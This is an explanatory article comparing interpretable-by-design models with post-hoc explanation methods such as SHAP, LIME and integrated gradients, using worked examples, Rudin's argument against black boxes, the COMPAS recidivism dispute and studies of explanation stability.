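# Explainable-by-design models and post-hoc explanations: sparsity, concept selection and the evidence for each approach

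## What separates a model that explains itself from an explanation added afterwards?

A machine-learning model is a function whose numerical settings a computer has fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and returns an output, such as a risk score or the name of a bird. Some models are short enough to read, but a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, can contain millions or billions of fitted numbers, too many for anyone to trace an output by hand. Researchers in explainable AI take two approaches to making such outputs understandable. Some build models whose computation a person can read, while others train whatever model predicts well and explain its outputs afterwards.

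A model that nobody can read is usually called a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses the term both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that its owner keeps secret. A model may fit only one of these senses. Publishing a company's secret five-line formula solves the problem, but a deep network is just as hard to follow after every weight has been published.

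A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces, leaving the model unchanged. A model is explainable by design if the explanation is part of its "forward function", in the phrase of Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable AI*, meaning the computation that turns the input into the output. Many papers call such models inherently interpretable or ante-hoc. An invented lender's score with three terms will serve as an example:

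risk = 2 × missed payments + 1 × open loans − 0.5 × years in current job

An applicant with 3 missed payments, 2 open loans and 4 years in the job scores 6 + 2 − 2 = 6. If the applicant asks why, the lender can give the whole calculation by reading out the three terms.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. The lender's three terms are perfectly faithful. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that an explanation of a black box often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. The paper settles for local fidelity, which requires the explanation to match the model's behaviour near the input in question. Matching behaviour is a weaker requirement than matching computation, since two functions can compute the same outputs in different ways.

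Stability is the degree to which similar inputs with the same prediction receive similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, call it robustness and measure it as a ratio. Write φ(x) for the explanation of input x, as a list of numbers. Then

L(x) = the largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ within a small distance of x

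A large L means a small change in the input can greatly alter the explanation. A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful. For example, a method that returned the same scores for every input would have L = 0 but would be useless.

### How the main post-hoc methods work

Most post-hoc methods use feature attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the output. When the features are pixels, the scores drawn over the image form a saliency map.

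Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) motivate **gradient saliency** in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* with a simple image classifier whose score for a class is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but a linear function approximates its score very close to any one image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass through the network computes them all. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest across the colour channels at each pixel, and drew the result as a map. The brightest pixels are those where a tiny change would move the score most.

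**Integrated gradients.** A derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of the input, and the function may be flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only feature and the output has changed. Their remedy is to choose a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information (a black image, for instance), and to average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The score of feature i is that average times the distance the feature has travelled:

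IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying it by the change in the input, 2, gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calls approximate the integral.

**Occlusion** needs no derivatives. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made that probability drop sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". For tabular data, the equivalent is to set one feature to its baseline value and record how far the output falls.

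**LIME.** The name stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues replace the black box, in the neighbourhood of one input, with a simple model fitted for the purpose:

1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many variants of the input by switching off random subsets of the parts.
3. Run the black box on every variant and record its output.
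4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a linear model g to the results, with at most K non-zero weights, so that the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², is as small as possible. Here π(z) is the closeness weight of variant z.

The K weights are the explanation. The procedure requires only the ability to query the model, which is why it works on any classifier.

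**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its players. Start with no feature known and the output at its expected value. Reveal the features one at a time, and credit each with the change in the expected output when it arrives. If features interact, the credit depends on the order of arrival, so average over all possible orders:

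φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only this rule has all three of these properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same.

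The formula does not specify how to compute v. To treat a feature as unknown, one can fill it in with values from other records, even if the resulting combination never occurs in reality, or only with values that fit the known features. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two choices give different Shapley values unless the features are independent. They also put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Beyond that, software estimates the scores from a sample.

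**Concept activation vectors.** Pixel scores don't measure whether a network uses a concept such as stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to test whether stripes matter to a trained network's recognition of zebras. A user collects example images of the concept (30 or so were enough in some of the paper's experiments) and a set of random images. The network processes both sets, and a linear classifier learns to separate them by their activations, the numbers that one chosen layer produces. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. For each zebra photograph, the method computes whether moving its activations slightly in that direction would raise the network's zebra score, and the result is the fraction of photographs for which it would. Any set of images, even a meaningless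 one, yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random images, and keep the concept only if the fraction differs consistently from one half.

### One function, three answers

Take the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6, with the baseline (0, 0).

The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁, so gradient saliency gives (3, 2). Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 6 to 0, so occlusion gives (6, 6). The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If x₁ is added first, the output stays at 0 because x₂ is still zero, and x₂ is then credited with all 6. In the opposite order, x₁ is credited with the 6, so the averages are (3, 3). For integrated gradients, the point at fraction α along the line from (0, 0)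 to the input is (2α, 3α), so x₁ scores 2 × ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 3 and x₂ scores 3 × ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 3.

| Method | Scores for x₁ and x₂ | Sum | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, 2 | 5 | How fast does the output change if this feature moves slightly? |
| Occlusion | 6, 6 | 12 | How much output disappears without this feature? |
| Shapley value | 3, 3 | 6 | What does this feature add on average, over all orders of arrival? |
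| Integrated gradients | 3, 3 | 6 | What does this feature add as all features grow together from the baseline? |

These numbers are all correct, but they differ because the whole output comes from the two features acting together, and the methods treat that joint effect differently. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows that occlusion counts an interaction in full for every feature involved, which is why its scores here add up to twice the output, while the Shapley value divides the interaction equally. A gradient measures a rate of change, so its scores need not add up to any particular total.

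The last two rows agree only because the function is a plain product. According to *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), integrated gradients divide a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, whereas the Shapley value divides it equally. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) gives the example x₁ + x₁x₂², which equals 20 at (2, 3). Its formulas give Shapley values of 11 and 9 and integrated gradients of 8 and 12. Both pairs add up to 20, but x₁ gets the larger share under Shapley values and x₂ gets it under integrated gradients.

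The baseline matters as much as the method. Sarpong and Commey make this point with the same product at (1, 1), and it also applies here. If the baseline is (2, 0) instead of (0, 0), only x₂ changes along the line, and integrated gradients give (0, 6). These attributions explain why the output is 6 rather than its value with x₁ already at 2 and x₂ at 0.

The table omits LIME because its result depends on how "nearby" is defined. Two features give four on/off variants, with outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 6. A linear fit that weights all four equally gives (3, 3). As the weight on the most distant variant, with both features off, shrinks towards zero, the fit approaches (6, 6). A version that jitters the two values slightly instead of switching them off gives a result close to the gradient, (3, 2).

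For the lender's score, the gradient returns the weights, (2, 1, −0.5). Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all return (6, 2, −2), the three terms that the lender read out. These three methods agree because the features don't interact and the slopes are constant, so there is no joint effect to divide and the order in which features are added doesn't matter. Their scores still depend on the baseline. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If the average applicant has missed one payment, the 3 missed payments score 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 instead of 6. Lundberg and Lee also write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Here, anyone can check the 4 against the lender's formula, and nobody needs it to see how the score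 was calculated.

### Between the two ends

The lender's score is readable because it is linear, it has few terms, and each term means something. Other linear models can have many terms, or terms with no clear meaning.

Sparsity means using only a few features, rules, weights or concepts, either in the whole model or for one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction based on hundreds or thousands of features, even if they can inspect every weight. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two, and adds that sparsity is useful in some domains but not others. One reason to want sparsity is simulatability, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines as a person's ability to inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output. A decision tree, which reaches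 its answer through a series of yes/no questions, loses that property as it grows. A single prediction from a very large tree may still use only a few of those questions, so its explanation can be sparse even though the model is not.

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, describe a sparse linear model that runs on embeddings, which are lists of unnamed numbers produced by another network. The model's arithmetic is short, but a reader learns nothing from it because the model lacks concepts. A concept is a property that a person can recognise and name, such as "has a curved beak", and that a model uses as an intermediate variable. Concept selection is the choice of which concepts a model may use, for the whole task or for each input. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts named concepts and then predicts the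 answer from them. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, remark that the distinction between post-hoc and explainable by design becomes subtler here, since a deep network still recognises the concepts.

For such reasons, Sokol and Vogt describe a "spectrum of opaqueness", on which a model's place depends partly on who is reading it. The lender's score is near the transparent end, a deep network with a saliency map is near the opaque end, and large trees and concept models lie in between. Sokol and Vogt classify an explanation by whether it comes from the model's own structure or from a second model built to imitate the first. The path that a program extracts from a large tree therefore counts as explainable design, even though the program runs after training. A LIME explanation counts as post-hoc because it imitates another model,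 even though it is itself a sparse linear model.

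## Why replace a black box instead of explaining it?

A lender whose score has three terms can answer a refused applicant by reading them out. A lender with a deep network needs a second method to produce an answer, and Rudin argues that such a lender should drop the network if a readable model would predict as well. The argument covers high-stakes decisions, such as those on credit, bail and medical treatment, and also the search for faults in a model. In outline it runs:

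1. People who make, check or contest a high-stakes decision need to know what the model actually computes.
2. A post-hoc explanation cannot guarantee them that knowledge, because it comes from a separate procedure whose account may differ from the computation.
3. An inherently interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which is faithful because it is the computation.
4. For most problems of this kind, some interpretable model predicts about as well as the best black box.
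5. Organisations should therefore use the interpretable model, and should accept a black box only after a serious attempt to find one has failed.

Without the fourth premise, the argument would show only that black boxes are hard to check, and a hospital might accept that if it meant missing fewer tumours.

Rudin bases this conclusion on five complaints about explained black boxes. One is that people assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin reproduces a chart from a 2016 funding call by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which accuracy falls as explainability rises, and points out that the chart isn't based on data and its axes have no units. When the data are tables with meaningful columns, Rudin writes, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance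 differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But reading the models exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin's theoretical reason for expecting a readable model to predict about as well as a black box is a conjecture about the Rashomon set, the set of all models of a given kind that predict about equally well on the same data. With finite data this set is often large, and the larger it is, the more likely it is to include a model that a person can read. This is a reason to search for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Rudin allows that some high-stakes problem may require a black box, but reports never having encountered one.

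Another complaint is that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful. If a simple model imitates a black box and agrees with it 90% of the time, then one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which. Even if the two models always agreed, the explanations could be wrong, because the imitation might use different features. For example, most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs are correlated with race, so an imitation could use race to reproduce many of the predictions, and its explanation would then wrongly attribute a Black man's predicted arrest to his race.

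Rudin also objects that explanations leave out too much. The paper shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Each map marks the pixels that matter without showing what the network does with them. Researchers tend to print only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem. Even so, Rudin grants that post-hoc methods can catch some faults. One network for reading chest X-rays was using the word "portable", which marks a type of X-ray equipment, and Rudin writes that an explained black box would have been enough to reveal this.

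The two remaining complaints are about information from outside the model and mistakes in its inputs. Rudin illustrates both with COMPAS and also uses it for the complaints about accuracy and faithfulness.

### The COMPAS case

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. US courts consult it when deciding on bail, parole and sentencing. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret.

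ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters tested the tool for racial bias in 2016. They obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and used the records of 6,172 defendants to fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The regression predicted whether COMPAS had given a person a medium or high score, based on race, sex, age in three bands, number of prior offences, degree of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no later offence, the fitted weights imply an 18% chance of a medium or high score if he is white and 26% if he is Black. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.45, which matches ProPublica's finding that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other things being equal.

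ProPublica presented the regression as a test for disparity. Rudin treats it as a surrogate, a second model that imitates the first, and objects that a surrogate's use of race does not show that COMPAS uses race. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to recover part of the real formula. According to the tool's documentation, only a person's current age and age at first arrest can lower the score. People whose first arrest is the current one, and whose other answers are all the least risky, should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. The lowest raw scores at each age should then trace the part of the formula that depends on age. When plotted, these scores followed a curve rather than the straight line the documentation implied.

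ProPublica's age bands put an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old in the same group, so if Black defendants were younger on average within a band, the regression would have attributed some of the effect of age to race. After subtracting the age curve, Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. They could not confirm this because their data lacked all 12 questionnaire items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse, some of which look like proxies for poverty. Only the company can check their reconstruction. The analysis undermines ProPublica's inference about race but does not show that COMPAS is free of racial bias.

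ProPublica also found a racial difference in COMPAS's errors, and this finding does not depend on a surrogate model. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black and 48% of white defendants as low risk. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories, tested the scales on pretrial defendants, for whom they were not designed, and ignored the accepted standards for detecting bias. In their own analysis, Black and white defendants with the same rating had roughly similar rearrest rates: 73% for white and 75% for Black defendants rated high risk, and 29% and 35% for those rated low. A readable formula would not have ended this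 dispute, which is partly about what fairness means. Rudin and colleagues themselves report that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

For the accuracy question, Rudin compares COMPAS with a model from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. It consists of three rules and a default, and the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction:

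1. If age is 18–20 and sex is male, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if age is 21–23 and the person has 2–3 prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A computer found these rules with a search that guarantees the best trade-off between training accuracy and length among the lists it considers. A 22-year-old with two priors falls under the second rule, while a 22-year-old with one prior gets the default. According to Rudin, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on the Broward County data. Matching COMPAS is a modest standard, because its predictions were correct for 65% of the 7,214 defendants in ProPublica's table, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

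None of these researchers proposes that courts adopt the list. Angelino and colleagues warn that it only predicts, and that it takes no account of causes or of how serious different mistakes are. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) write in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, a reply to the company, that they are "not recommending" the list, and that its advantage is that people can see what it computes and criticise it. For instance, anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record, but for a 19-year-old woman only if she has more than three priors.

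An open formula also makes it easier for judges to combine a score with outside information. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to factor it in themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Even those who do can't tell how much weight to give it without seeing how many points the formula gives for age or past offences.

The complaint about input errors rests on a calculation. Rudin says that computing COMPAS takes more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, the share of forms with at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. The company disputes the number of inputs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 study that made a similar claim, states that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the 137 items on the questionnaire serve to assess a defendant's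 needs. Rudin and colleagues accept that the score for violent reoffending draws on at most 26 of the 137. Both counts may be right, since the formula combines a few subscales and each subscale summarises several answers. The estimate is very sensitive to the count:

| Entries that can affect the score | Forms with at least one error, at 1% per entry |
|---|---|
| 130 | 73% |
| 26 | 23% |
| 6 | 6% |
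| 3 (the rule list) | 3% |

The 1% rate is an assumption, and not every typing error changes a score. Wrong criminal records have produced wrong COMPAS scores in documented cases. But Rudin and colleagues note that similar mistakes have occurred with transparent scoring systems, and that at least one led to the release of a man who then committed a murder. A short formula leaves fewer chances for error and makes errors easier to find, but it can't correct a false record.

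COMPAS is also a poor example for an argument about explaining complicated models. Human experts designed it without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin notes that the model described in its documentation would be readable if the company published it. The case is therefore stronger evidence against secrecy than against complexity. It still shows how a surrogate can mislead, and that a very short model can match a commercial product on one county's data.

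### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin makes a strong version of the complaint about faithfulness, that explanations "must be wrong". She argues that an explanation that matched the model completely would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. This argument works well against surrogates, because a simple model that agreed with the black box on every input could replace it.

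Many explanations, however, describe much less than the whole model. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome. Suppose the lender with the three-term score refuses anyone who scores 5 or more. The applicant with 3 missed payments, 2 open loans and 4 years in the job scored 6. With 2 missed payments, the applicant would have scored 4 and the lender would have approved the loan. That explanation is completely true, though it leaves much of the formula undescribed. A counterfactual explanation of a deep network can be just as true, and running the network once on the altered input is enough to check it.

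Sokol and Vogt observe that counterfactuals usually come from a separate algorithm but still accurately describe the model's predictive behaviour, though only partially and for one case at a time. Their defence of post-hoc methods is limited, because they still consider separate explanatory models unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, whom Rudin cites, go further and favour counterfactuals as a way to inform people about automated decisions without opening the black box.

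In reply, Rudin questions whether counterfactuals are enough, without disputing their truth. The hypothetical applicant could also have got under the threshold with no open loans, or with three more years in the job. A useful explanation would name the change that is easiest for that person, but the lender seldom knows which one that is. How hard each change is may also shift as the person tries to follow the advice, for example if a pay rise turns out to be harder to get than expected. Counterfactuals also give a judge little help in weighing facts that are missing from the database.

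These are good reasons to want more than a counterfactual, but they also imply that an explanation can be partial without being wrong. This leaves a narrower claim, that no explanation simpler than the model can reproduce all of its behaviour. How much this matters depends on the question. An applicant who wants to know what would have changed the outcome may need only the counterfactual, but an auditor looking for a fault somewhere in the model needs to know much more.

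### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes a more recent version of the argument without claiming that explanations must be wrong. It comes from Guide Labs, a company that built the language model Steerling-8B to be explainable by design. The paper defines faithfulness relative to a set of interventions, which are changes a user might make to the input or the model's internal variables, and splits faithfulness into two conditions.

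Agreement requires the explanation's scores to predict what an intervention will do. Write Δ for the change in the model's output score when someone actually makes the intervention, and Δ̂ for the change that the explanation implies. Then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for every intervention in the set, where ξ is the error the user will tolerate. Validity requires that the model's training covered the altered states. Otherwise the measured change may reflect how the model behaves on strange inputs, which can differ from the role the feature plays in ordinary ones.

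How well an explanation's scores agree with the model can depend on which inputs are set to zero. For the function x₁ · x₂ at the input (2, 3), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 6, which matches the occlusion score for x₁ but not its Shapley value of 3. Setting both inputs to zero also lowers the output by 6, which matches the sum of the two Shapley values, but the two occlusion scores add up to 12. The features in the lender's formula do not interact, so the scores (6, 2, −2) are exact for every combination of terms set to zero.

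Madsen and colleagues assign each common post-hoc method to the condition that it violates:

| Method | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: a classifier trained to read a concept from a network's activations | Agreement | Activations can contain information that the network does not use. |
| Sparse autoencoder: a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary | Agreement | Features that reconstruct the activations well need not cause the output. |
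| Gradient methods | Agreement | The effect of a tiny change may not predict the effect of removing a feature. |
| Occlusion and SHAP | Validity | Zeros, grey patches and random words may be unlike anything in the training data. |
| Chain of thought: reasoning that a language model writes out with its answer | Agreement | Standard training does not tie the written reasoning to the internal computation. |

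Madsen and colleagues add that each of these methods "can in principle succeed", but they object that ordinary training rewards only prediction, so nothing guarantees that they will. This claim is weaker than Rudin's and easier to defend, and it makes faithfulness something researchers can test for a particular model and method. If researchers test a post-hoc explanation and find that it meets both conditions, they have answered the objection in that case. The conditions also apply to models built for interpretability, whose designers have to show that their concept scores predict the effects of interventions.

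Counterfactuals do well on agreement, since the method finds them by running the model on altered inputs, but their validity is less certain. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) studies the closely related problem of whether a counterfactual is justified, meaning that a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the model's decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a region cut off from such examples, where the model's output may be an accident of training.

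The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on ProPublica's data. They then sampled points around each test case, as far out as the nearest correctly classified training example with the opposite prediction, and checked which sampled counterfactuals had such a path. For 81% of test cases, at least one sampled counterfactual had no such path. Across the other datasets and models, the figure ranged from 29% to 63%.

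Unjustified counterfactuals are a real danger, but few of the explanations produced for ProPublica's data, the example closest to COMPAS, were unjustified, even among the riskiest cases. Laugel and colleagues ran three counterfactual methods on the cases where unjustified points made up at least a quarter of those sampled. On ProPublica's data, 94% to 98% of the resulting counterfactuals were justified. The lowest figure on any dataset was 63%, for a small set of iris flower measurements. Laugel and colleagues also point out that some models, including logistic regression, have no isolated pockets.

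### Rudin's proposals and the law

Rudin argues that organisations keep buying black boxes, even where readable models are as accurate, mainly because companies can make money by selling them. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but would struggle to charge for three rules that a judge could memorise. Readable models also take more computation and expert time to build. Defenders of secrecy say that it stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward genuine improvement, so that someone who raises their credit score has become a better borrower.

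Rudin makes two policy proposals. The stronger one would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model exists that performs equally well. A company that sold a black box anyway might be liable for something like false advertising. To replace the lost licence fees, a funder could pay the developer of an interpretable model a lump sum and release the model to the public. Rudin acknowledges that applying this ban too broadly could drive companies away from work that benefits society. Under the weaker proposal, an organisation could introduce a black box but would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

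The stronger rule is hard to apply in practice, because someone would have to establish that no adequate interpretable model exists. The certificate that comes with an optimal rule list helps a little, because it shows the best that a list of that kind can do on the training data, but a different kind of interpretable model might do better. The weaker rule avoids this difficulty, but an organisation that wanted to keep its black box could make a poor attempt at an interpretable model and report its low accuracy.

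European law has focused on explanations. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Rudin read the European rules as requiring only an explanation, and found it unclear whether that explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this uncertainty in 2025, when it held in a credit-scoring case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also gives a right to an explanation to people adversely affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Neither the ruling nor Article 86 requires an organisation to replace a black box with an interpretable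 model.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS in 2016, in *State v. Loomis*. As Rudin and colleagues recount, the court rejected the challenge to the tool because its scores are only advisory and judges may disregard them. It required sentencing reports that include a score to warn that the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors. The company says that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and the scoring process, but defendants do not have that access.

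## How much can a small change in the input alter a post-hoc explanation?

Stability is easier to check than faithfulness, which requires an independent way of finding out what the model computes. To test stability, a researcher changes the input slightly, confirms that the prediction is the same, and compares the two explanations. For images, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, define a network's interpretation as fragile if someone can make a second image that looks the same to a person and gets the same label from the network, but receives a substantially different explanation.

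One such image is enough to show fragility in this sense, but it doesn't show how often a user would run into the problem. That depends on where the second input comes from. Random noise imitates small measurement errors. Two nearly identical real records, such as those of two defendants of the same age with almost the same history, show what people would find if they compared their explanations. An optimisation program can also search for the tiny change that alters the explanation most, which gives something close to the worst case near that input. Such a change would rarely occur by accident, but someone could use it deliberately to mislead an auditor.

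### Measures of stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola estimate L(x), the largest ratio of explanation change to input change near x, because most post-hoc methods don't allow an exact calculation. They do this in two ways. In the first, an optimiser tries a limited number of nearby points (200 for most methods, 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower) and keeps the largest ratio. In the second, they use only real test records close to x. They chose the second for the COMPAS data, which are categorical, because adding 0.01 to a category has little meaning.

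No value of L separates stable explanations from unstable ones. The lender's formula has the same gradient for every applicant, so gradient saliency has L = 0. If the lender reports the three terms instead, one more missed payment moves the first term by 2, and L = 2, though nobody would call those terms unstable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use L only to compare methods, and even that comparison depends on the scale of each method's scores, because doubling all of a method's scores doubles its L.

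Another difficulty is that two inputs can look alike to a person while the model treats them differently. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) describes later measures that allow for this by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal representation or output, instead of the change in the input. An explanation then counts as less unstable if it changed because the model's processing changed. The paper's own experiments concern variation between repeated runs on one input.

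Other measures ignore the size of the scores and compare only their order. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that stay among the top k. Spearman's rank correlation compares the full rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the number of places that feature i moves, and n is the number of features. ρ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose an explanation ranks six features in the order A, B, C, D, E, F. If noise swaps C and D, ρ is 0.94, but only two of the original top three features remain in the top three. If noise swaps A with B and E with F, ρ is lower, at 0.89, although the top three still contains the same features. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether an explanation is stable because one uses ρ and the other counts how many top features remain.

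### The experiments of 2017 to 2019

Ghorbani and colleagues tested explanations of 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, that a small network called SqueezeNet had classified correctly. They explained each prediction with gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the input with a baseline and passes the differences back through the network layer by layer. They first added random noise to the photographs, raising or lowering every pixel by 8 on what is usually a scale from 0 to 255. The predicted labels stayed the same, but for all three methods, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000.

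This figure probably overstates what a viewer would notice, because many top pixels can be replaced by neighbouring pixels while the map still highlights the same dog. A 224 × 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated sets of 1,000 would share only about 2%. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues report that the noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, although small patches were sensitive.

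Searches under the same limit on pixel changes altered the maps far more. One search lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest. Another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, which produced the most visible changes. Ghorbani and colleagues could also use a search to shift the map's focus to a region they chose. In a photograph of a trailer truck, a change of at most 8 per pixel shifted the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck, and the network still recognised the truck. Integrated gradients was the most stable method on every measure. Explanations were more stable on the small images of another dataset, CIFAR-10.

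The same researchers tested explanations that point to training examples instead of pixels. An influence function estimates how much the model's error on one input would change if a given training example had counted for more during training. The researchers used 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, and a network that classified 97.5% of its validation images correctly. They searched for small changes to each picture that would reduce the influence of its three most influential training images. With changes of at most 8 per pixel, only two of the top five training images stayed in the top five on average, and the influence scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise of about 10 per pixel had much less effect, leaving a rank correlation of 0.8. For one sunflower picture, the most influential training images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red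 roses, even though the network became more confident that the picture showed a sunflower.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested a wider range of methods in 2018. On tabular data, they trained random forests and explained the predictions with LIME and SHAP. In a housing dataset, their search found two extremely similar records with considerably different explanations. They then trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. When they added random noise to a digit, the probability of the predicted digit barely changed, but the explanations varied, sometimes dramatically for LIME and occlusion. Changes found by search significantly affected all seven methods they tried on the digits. LIME did worst, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute to its sparse explanations built from patches of pixels.

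In their most vivid example, they gave a photograph of a bull mastiff to a ResNet, a much deeper network. A search found an altered version that is mostly indistinguishable from the original by eye. The probability of "bull mastiff" went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the saliency map looked remarkably different. The search takes a lot of computation on large photographs, so they ran it on only a few. The example therefore shows that an explanation can change greatly while the prediction stays nearly constant, but not how common this is.

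Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested LIME and SHAP on an artificial dataset with two features. Both methods gave stable explanations of a linear classifier. When the classifier was a two-layer neural network, the explanations varied considerably between neighbouring points and the two methods often contradicted each other.

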